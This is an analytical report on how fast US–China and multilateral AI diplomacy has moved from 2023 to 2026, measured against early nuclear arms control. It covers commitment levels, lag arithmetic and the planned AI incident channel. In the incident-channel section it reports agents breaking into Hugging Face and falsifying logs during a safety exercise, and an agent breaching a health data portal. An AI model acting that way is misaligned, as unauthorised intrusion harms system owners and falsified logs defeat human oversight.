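# The pace of AI diplomacy since 2023 compared with early Cold War arms control

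## What is being timed and how

AI diplomacy is the effort of governments to agree on how to handle the dangers of advanced AI. Its present phase began on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable AI models. Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would talk about AI. By late 2026 the two governments had held those talks, affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or misuse. They had signed no legally binding agreement on AI.

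The obvious comparison for judging whether AI diplomacy is moving fast enough is early nuclear arms control. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Washington and Moscow did not sign limits on their long-range missiles and missile defences until 1972. Three years of AI diplomacy look fast next to those 27 years, but may look slow next to the speed at which AI systems improve. Whether the Cold War comparison is fair depends partly on the history and partly on which dates are used. The dates have to be settled first, because a careless choice can produce almost any answer.

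### What each kind of step obliges a state to do

A declaration is a joint statement by governments that records a shared view or intention. A government that later ignores it breaks no law, though it may lose some credibility with the others. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026), a short study from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, describes the Bletchley declaration and its 2024 successor from Seoul as non-binding and closer to signalling than to anything institutional. It also cites an assessment that put companies' average compliance with their voluntary promises to the White House at 53%. That figure concerns firms, so it is only a rough hint of how well states keep unenforced promises.

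A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they may build. The best-known kind is a hotline, a direct line between two governments for use in a crisis. Advance notice of a missile test is another. At most, such a measure obliges a state to keep the line working or send the notice. The US–China incident channel is a confidence-building measure.

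A binding agreement is a treaty or other text that creates obligations under international law. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of how arms control treaties come about, defines an arms control treaty as a legally binding agreement that limits the production, deployment, use or other behaviour connected with a particular weapon or type of weapon. This definition excludes the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states restrict their own missile exports without a treaty.

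The two categories overlap because one describes the content of a step and the other its legal force. The Biological Weapons Convention binds its members, yet according to Bennett it has no verification system beyond voluntary "confidence-building" declarations about biological activities. Two governments can also set up a hotline through a binding agreement without limiting their arsenals. For timing, it makes sense to count a hotline as a mechanism whatever its legal form, since a communication link is a different achievement from a limit on weapons.

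### Six levels of commitment

Comparing the speed of two eras requires choosing which milestones to time. This report uses a six-step scale of commitment levels.

| Level | What the governments have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting held | Their officials have met on the subject | US–China talks on AI in Geneva, 2024 |
| 2. Statement agreed | They have endorsed common words | Bletchley declaration, 2023 |
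| 3. Mechanism agreed | They have settled on a standing arrangement | US–China channel for AI incidents, 2026 |
| 4. Mechanism operating | They have put the arrangement to work | Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 |
| 5. Binding agreement | They have accepted legal obligations | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| 6. Binding agreement with verification | They have also accepted a way of checking compliance | START, 1991 |

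The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, without requiring inspectors. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls it straightforwardly self-enforcing because each side could easily see whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could respond by doing the same. AI diplomacy has also produced a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, though it is not an agreement between Washington and Beijing. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, follows its negotiation.

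START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, came late in the Cold War and is a full example of the top level. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which argues for an international agreement to limit AI development, treats START as perhaps the closest precedent because of its detailed technical requirements and its system for verifying compliance. The 1972 agreements reached the same level with less intrusive verification. Fearon writes that Moscow would not let American inspectors onto its territory but accepted "national technical means", a euphemism for spy satellites and similar tools.

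The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) sorts arms control agreements by degree of verification into those with outside checks, those under which states report on themselves without verification, those that only let parties raise concerns, and those with none of these. Nearly 40% fall into the last group. A treaty that stops at level five is therefore quite ordinary, and an AI agreement without inspectors is not necessarily half-finished by the standards of arms control.

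Governments also don't always move up the scale in order. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had limits and inspectors, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that it was deliberately made a political agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's consent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, yet its Preparatory Commission already runs part of the monitoring system, and the people Bennett interviewed credit that system with much of the norm against testing.

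### Three choices behind any figure for pace

The choice of start date matters most. Bennett divides the life of a treaty into an initiation phase before formal negotiations, a negotiation phase that ends when the parties adopt a text, and a phase of adoption and verification after that. Drawing on 21 interviews and ten treaties, Bennett concludes that experts usually work out definitions and possible checks years or even decades before formal talks open, then wait for the politics to allow them. Serious work on the Limited Test Ban Treaty began in July 1963 and the parties signed it in August, which gives a wait of weeks. But by then, as Fearon notes, the United States and the Soviet Union had been bargaining over a comprehensive ban for six years, and a count from Hiroshima gives eighteen. All three figures are correct, so early Cold War arms control can look fast or slow depending on the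 start date.

A comparison between eras should therefore pair events of the same kind, such as two technological shocks or two first agreements to talk. The pairing is never perfect; for example, no single day in the history of AI corresponds to 6 August 1945.

The comparison also depends on which steps count. AI diplomacy has produced many declarations but no binding limits between the leading powers. Meetings are harder to classify, because governments sometimes meet without wanting an agreement. Fearon argues that what arms control bargaining took place in the 1950s was not serious, especially on the American side, and that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles cared more about winning the battle for public opinion. A delegation's intentions are hard to date, so this report records only that a meeting took place.

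The third choice is whether to date a step from its announcement, its signature or its first day of operation. The difference was small for the Washington–Moscow hotline, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963 and had running by the end of August. For treaties it can be very large. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined the gap between signature and ratification (the domestic act by which a state accepts a treaty as law) in a database of 128 arms control agreements. For the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapon sales between countries, they count 33 states that have signed but never ratified, although they add that current UN records put the number at 25. The United States signed, did not ratify, and announced in 2019 that it was pulling out.

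The Uppsala team also tested whether a treaty's design explains such gaps, and found no statistically significant link with the number of verification mechanisms, dispute procedures or parties. Bennett finds that a verification regime makes a treaty harder to conclude, but that finding concerns agreement on a text, while the Uppsala team studied what happens after signature. Inspections may well delay agreement without delaying the steps that follow. It is clearest to date an agreed mechanism by its announcement, an operating mechanism by its first use, and a treaty by its signature, with its entry into force listed alongside.

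### From days to doublings

With those choices made, the arithmetic is short. The lag is the time from the start date to a diplomatic step:

lag = step date − start date

A lag in days allows a comparison between the two eras' diplomats. It does not show how far the technology moved while they talked. For that one needs a doubling time, the time in which a measured quantity doubles. A common quantity for AI is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Then:

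doublings elapsed = lag ÷ doubling time

growth factor = 2^(doublings elapsed)

With the meeting at Woodside on 15 November 2023 as the start and the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as the step, the lag is 181 days. As an illustration, if the time horizon (the length of task that models can handle) doubled every 120 days, it would double 1.51 times during the lag (181 ÷ 120) and grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.51). With a doubling time of 90 days the factor would be 4.0, and with 210 days it would be 1.8.

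The choice of start date distorts the comparison even more. The table varies only that date, keeping the Geneva talks as the step and 120 days as the assumed doubling time.

| Start date | Lag | Doublings | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside meeting, 15 November 2023 | 181 days | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Bletchley summit opens, 1 November 2023 | 195 days | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 531 days | 4.4 | 21 |

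The lag roughly triples between the first row and the last, while the growth factor rises more than sevenfold, because the lag is in the exponent. An error in the doubling time also affects the exponent. The formula assumes a constant pace, so if doubling speeds up during a wait, an average taken over earlier years will understate how far the technology has moved. The growth factor measures only the chosen quantity. A time horizon three times as long does not mean three times the danger, just as twice as many warheads did not make a nuclear war twice as bad.

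### Treaties that do not exist and talks that failed

The lag formula cannot be applied to a step that has no date. The United States and China, for example, have no binding agreement on AI, so the only measure is an open interval, the time that has passed so far without one. From Woodside to 7 October 2026, that interval was 1,057 days. If the two governments ever sign a binding agreement, the lag from Woodside will be longer than that.

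Treating an open interval as finished wrongly implies that a treaty arrived on the day of counting, while leaving it out makes diplomacy look quicker than it is. Suppose one negotiation ended in agreement after 12 months, another after 24, and a third is still running at 36. The two finished negotiations average 18 months. Including the third at 36 months raises the average to 24, and that average will rise as the third negotiation continues.

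Selection bias causes the same problem on a larger scale. Histories of arms control mostly cover treaties and leave out talks that failed. Bennett's ten cases came from 35 treaties that states had already enacted, and the criteria included ratifications and compliance, so the sample favours success in two ways. Fearon observes that when bargaining turned serious in the early 1960s, it focused on an issue that could be monitored with the available technology. The quick treaty was therefore on a subject that made fast agreement possible.

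No comparable count of failed arms control talks is at hand, but trade diplomacy suggests how large the distortion can be. *Choosing not to conclude* (Konken 2021) traced attempts by the United States and Canada between 1980 and 2020 to negotiate preferential trade agreements, which lower barriers only among their members. Of 68 attempts, 46% failed, meaning that the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12. Successful and ongoing negotiations had lasted 21.8 months on average, and failed ones 36.6.

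Konken's averages imply that the 68 negotiations took 1,942 months in total, of which the failures account for about 1,134. (The paper's text assigns all 1,942 months to the failures, which its own tables contradict.) The negotiations produced 35 agreements. On the crude assumption that every month of talks has the same chance of success, that is one agreement for every 55 months of talks, two and a half times the average for the talks that did not fail. Trade deals are a poor stand-in for nuclear treaties, because governments can live with ordinary tariffs, and Konken finds that they abandoned talks more readily once they had many agreements. But a list of only the successful talks would have left out most of the negotiating time.

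### How long treaty negotiations last

Political scientists and economists have studied the length of negotiations, mostly to find out why some talks take longer than others. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, collected data on 168 multilateral agreements and tested how negotiation length was affected by who was involved, the number of parties and the agreement's intended duration. The clearest result was that when an intergovernmental organisation such as the UN made the first proposal, negotiations on security agreements took longer, while negotiations on other subjects took less time. Because all 168 cases ended in an agreement, the study cannot show how likely negotiations are to succeed.

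Rose and Moser, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured the time from the start of talks to their conclusion for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor raises or lowers the chance that ongoing talks will conclude at a given moment, and found that talks with more countries took longer. Konken similarly found an average of about three parties in successful or ongoing negotiations and about ten in failed ones. Judged by the number of parties alone, talks between two governments, such as the US–Soviet or US–China ones, should have an advantage over a world summit.

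Other research measures how long agreements are meant to last, rather than how long they take to negotiate. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, drew a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one has a fixed term. Over 80% of the economic agreements have an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also uses a random sample across issue areas, reports that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with a fixed term or an otherwise short expected life.

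Fearon had explained why sixteen years earlier. States that want to cooperate must first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then enforce the one they choose. A long future makes enforcement easier, since a cheat has more to lose from retaliation, but it also makes bargaining harder. Holding out for a year forfeits one year's benefits, while better terms bring gains every year the deal lasts, so governments will accept more delay to improve a deal they expect to last longer. Fearon interprets the early arms race as a costly standoff in which each side hoped the other would give in first. Dulles wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return.

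Whether negotiations start and how long they last also seem to have different causes. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, modelled 198 trade negotiations after 1990 in two stages, first whether countries began talks and then how long the talks took. Differences between the countries' existing agreements affected whether talks began but not how long they took. Democracies finished sooner than autocracies, but this advantage faded once about a fifth or more of a proposed treaty's provisions went beyond what the parties had already accepted elsewhere. Nearly all the provisions in a first treaty on a new subject are new, which is a reason to expect it to take longer than the treaties that copy it.

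## US–China talks on AI, November 2023 to December 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two sessions on AI that both governments acknowledge, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Nearly everything else on the bilateral record comes from meetings between the presidents. After each presidential meeting, Washington and Beijing published separate accounts rather than a joint text on AI, so the agreed wording is what the two accounts have in common.

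The table lists the steps in order. A summit that ran over several days carries the date of its last day.

| Date | Step | Commitment level | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside that officials will talk about AI | 2, statement agreed | – |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | 1, meeting held | 181 |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | 2, statement agreed | 186 |
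| 15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | 2, statement agreed | 545 |
| 20 September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks in New York | 1, meeting held | 128 |
| 25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an incident channel and a standing dialogue | 3, mechanism agreed | 5 |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the US side reports a pledge on military AI | 1, or 2 on the US account | 55 |

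The two governments took three steps in the first year, none in the next eighteen months, and four in the six months after that. They first agreed on a mechanism 1,045 days after the Woodside summit. By 4 December 2026, 1,115 days after the summit, they had not reached a binding agreement.

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco, during the week of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through talks between the two governments. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed a government dialogue on AI among the meeting's results, along with cooperation against illegal drugs and the resumption of high-level military contacts. This belongs at level two because both governments promised talks, though such a promise is about the least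 they could agree on.

The promised talks took six months to begin. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, met in Bangkok and discussed holding them that spring. In late April Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in Beijing that officials would meet within weeks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one, which also included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet. American officials had told reporters beforehand that US controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation.

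Afterward, the White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the two sides had exchanged views on their approaches to AI safety and risk. It added that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Foreign Ministry in Beijing said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI and had supported the United Nations as the main forum for global rules. The two accounts agree on little more than that officials discussed risk, and the governments issued no joint statement. Geneva therefore ranks only as a meeting held. No second session took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

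### What the two sides affirmed in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, again around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. The statement on nuclear weapons was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control over nuclear use, and earlier in 2024 an American official had publicly urged Beijing and Moscow to do the same.

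The Chinese account of the Lima meeting contains the same two commitments in nearly the same words, so negotiators probably agreed on the wording in advance. That makes Lima the firmest of the level-two steps, even though the presidents signed nothing. The accounts otherwise differ. In Beijing's version, Xi also told Biden that a "small yard, high fence" was no way for a major country to behave. The Biden administration had used that phrase to describe its own policy of tightly guarding a few key technologies.

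The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so both militaries can still use AI in early warning, in intelligence analysis or in drawing up options for the people who decide. It also includes no way to check what either side does. A government that wanted to avoid firm limits on its use of AI could accept it without giving up much, which may help explain why the two presidents could agree on it two months before one of them left office.

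### Eighteen months without a step

The next step came 545 days after Lima. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. He and Xi did not meet until 30 October 2025, 348 days after Lima, in Busan, South Korea, according to Wikipedia's *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. In Beijing's account of the meeting, Xi named AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, but the two presidents did not agree on any talks about it.

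The change of administration and the trade war are the obvious explanations. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Trump escalated the trade war in 2025 and that China responded to the tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The governments had more urgent disputes than AI, and the officials who had run the Geneva talks for Washington had left office with Biden.

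Yet a lack of contact cannot be the whole explanation, because American and Chinese trade officials met repeatedly during those months. The New York session of September 2026 took place within the eighth round of their consultations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports the Commerce Ministry's statement that the session was the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. The seven earlier rounds therefore included no AI dialogue, which suggests that neither government gave AI risk much priority in 2025. This is an inference from the timing of the meetings, and confirming it would take testimony from officials on either side.

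According to Wikipedia, the war between the United States and Iran pushed Trump's planned visit to Beijing from the first week of April 2026 to May, so the last part of the delay had nothing to do with AI or trade.

### The Beijing summit and the road to New York

Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The two presidents agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a shared commitment to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" but presents the results mainly as gains for American workers, farmers and industry.

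Observers disagreed about how much the AI promise was worth. The Fudan commentary credits the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted specialists in US–China science and technology for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they considered the promise of the new consultation channels uncertain. They had reason for caution, because shortly before the summit Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

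In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued over the summer that discussing AI safety with Beijing would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Reuters first reported plans for an official session on 21 July. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared it was losing the race. In November, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave nearly the opposite explanation, saying that Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead gave him more leeway to approve the discussions. The timing of the talks fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't show which is right.

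Beijing was slow to confirm a date. At a press conference on 7 September, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked whether an AI dialogue would take place in the middle of the month. The Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides kept in touch on AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026), a report on 凤凰网, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix.

Thirteen days later, on Sunday 20 September, the delegations met in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Bessent proposed a system through which each government would alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the delegations kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the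 proposal. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, after several on trade.

The New York talks came 859 days, or just over 28 months, after the Geneva talks. This is the longest gap so far between two steps of the same kind. The wait between promising talks and holding them fell from 181 days in 2023–24 to 128 days in 2026.

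### Why Beijing calls the New York session the first

On 24 September He Yadong, the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China–US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report of the press conference by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, but their trade officials had not held one before. The report leaves out the qualification when it introduces his remark, as does the Global Times headline, which turned a claim about one set of talks into a general one.

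The wording also reflects a change in who is responsible. In Geneva, a Foreign Ministry official met White House and State Department staff who worked on technology and security. In New York, a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary led the delegations. They were far more senior but worked mainly on tariffs. Senior economic officials can get quick decisions from their presidents, as events that week showed. But the AI talks now depend on a trade relationship that has broken down before, and a new tariff dispute could suspend both the trade talks and the AI talks.

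Counting the dialogue from New York in September 2026, as Beijing does, also shortens the record, because the crisis mechanism then took five days to produce. It took 864 days counting from Geneva and 1,045 counting from Woodside. Reports that the United States and China moved from a first dialogue to a crisis channel within a week leave out the Geneva dialogue.

### The incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

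Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments issued separate statements on the results on 26 September, so counting from publication rather than the end of the visit would add one day to the intervals. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They had also agreed to set up a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and to hold the next exchange in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the November meeting the "next round", which would make the New York session the first round of a dialogue that the leaders did not formally establish until five days later.

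The White House described both results in similar terms but with different vocabulary. It called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" for the technology. The Chinese statement kept the older term. The two sides also differed slightly on timing. The White House promised a meeting by November, while the Chinese side promised one in November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

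None of this affects the substance, because both governments separately recorded the same two commitments, a standing channel and a standing dialogue. Both are mechanisms, which makes the September agreement the first bilateral step on AI to reach level three. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the dialogue could also serve as a confidence-building measure. In VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, he suggested that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

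At the White House in September, Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What would count as an incident

An incident channel can fail if officials report so much that the other side may stop paying attention, or so little that it isn't warned when it matters. The risk of either depends on details that the two governments had not published by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that their public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models.

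The basic question is what "incident" covers. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked AFP whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash. Each would call for a different conversation. A government whose company has had a model stolen may suspect the other country, and would then be unlikely to report the theft through a shared channel.

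Experts who spoke to VOA proposed several thresholds. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. His threshold is much lower than Chan's, because many break-ins by AI agents cause little damage. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident touching nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach the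 leaders of both countries quickly.

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack. This is the strongest argument for the channel, but it is also a difficult case, because an accident and an attack may look alike from outside, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A warning therefore needs some technical evidence, and sharing that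 evidence may expose a company's systems or a state's methods. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Triolo also argues that before either government can warn the other, it first needs a domestic system that requires the major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing those reports on and appoint technical staff to do it, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Taken literally, this sequence means that much of the remaining work on the channel is domestic, and progress may depend as much on lawmakers and regulators in each country as on the next summit.

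In a close parallel, Washington and Beijing also agreed at the same summit in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which have far more practice at this than AI officials do. Working groups met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that the militaries were still working to finalise a memorandum in November, and that differing views within the American administration had slowed progress.

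### The Shenzhen pledge on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, Bessent had told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

Bessent announced the result that drew attention in a CNBC interview on 20 November, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second could allow the drone to do so without a human. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes both statements and a later one from the same interview,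 in which Bessent speaks only of a "major military operation". The narrower reading is probably safer.

VOA found that the pledge was not in any written statement released after the talks. According to Xinhua's account, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That account describes a general wish about AI and does not mention the armed forces. The Chinese Foreign Ministry used similar language, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that it named no specific limits on military systems. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint written statement after a three-way meeting that followed. The Korea Times lists its subjects as United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction,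 energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts.

The table therefore puts Shenzhen at level one, and at level two only by the American account. In Lima, both governments published matching sentences about a narrow subject. After Shenzhen, the United States described a much broader commitment and China published something vaguer. The presidents may well have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but a Chinese official could later deny it without contradicting anything China published.

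The American side also left the pledge undefined. The Czech report asks whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He believes that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be formally involved but would add very little judgment.

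On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June that aimed to preserve human accountability and judgment in the military, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate, reasonable regulations that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He also repeated that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Bessent saw no contradiction between these positions, since in his view a rule about human involvement in major operations has nothing to do with competition.

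### Chip controls during the same months

Throughout this period the United States limited China's access to the advanced chips needed to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department tightened its rules in October 2023, four weeks before Woodside, and again on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Lima. In 2025 the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then relented. By November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, although Bessent said that they were ordering few. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted access further. According to 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters, the new measures cover chips in overseas data centres, whose computing power Chinese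 firms might otherwise rent. China's Commerce Ministry complained about these rules on 1 December. In Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, its spokesperson also objects to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, which the ministry considers baseless. The talks continued despite the controls but did not slow them. One reason may be that Washington refused to negotiate over export controls in 2024 and the delegations left chips out of the New York session in 2026. This kept the biggest dispute out of the AI talks, but it also kept the talks from limiting what either side may build.

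### The November round and the meeting in Miami

The two governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, another Taiwanese report, gives 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed. It describes the two teams working out the agenda, participants and topics in meetings held both in person and online, within the framework of the trade consultations. As of 4 December, no confirmation had emerged that the session took place, and the date rests on that one report. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November could loosely satisfy the September promise, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue.

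The dialogue's place on the commitment scale depends on whether officials met on 27 November. If they did, the dialogue would be operating, which is level four. Otherwise, it would still be an agreed arrangement whose only session took place before the leaders established it.

The incident channel is easier to classify. As of 4 December, 70 days after the agreement, it remains at level three. In mid-November AFP was still describing the Shenzhen meeting as an attempt to bring the idea closer to reality, and there is no public evidence that either government has since opened the line or sent a warning through it. The delay is not unusual, given that the two governments have yet to define an incident. The experts who spoke to VOA had asked for little from the November talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the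 risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because the trade war truce expires on 10 January 2027 and the two sides still disagree over rare earth supplies. No AI agenda item for the meeting was public by 4 December. In November, Chan said "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

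## Summits, UN bodies and treaties on AI since 2023

The United States and China have also discussed AI with dozens of other governments at summits, at the United Nations and in talks on the law of war. These forums have produced far more agreed text than the bilateral talks, including a treaty that China has not signed. Some of the work is also older than the bilateral talks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, began work on its AI convention in 2019, and governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets for 13 years. When a text came close to constraining armed forces or the companies that build the most capable models, the United States, China or both usually stayed out or objected.

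### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Four governments have hosted a general summit on AI since November 2023, and Switzerland will host the fifth. Each row gives the date the summit closed or, for New Delhi, the date the declaration appeared.

| Date | Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Commitment level | Days since previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | 2, statement agreed | – |
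| 22 May 2024 | Seoul | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | 2 | 202 |
| 11 February 2025 | Paris | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the US or UK | 2 | 265 |
| 21 February 2026 | New Delhi | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US and China | 2 | 375 |
| 22 June 2027 | Geneva (planned) | – | – | 486 |

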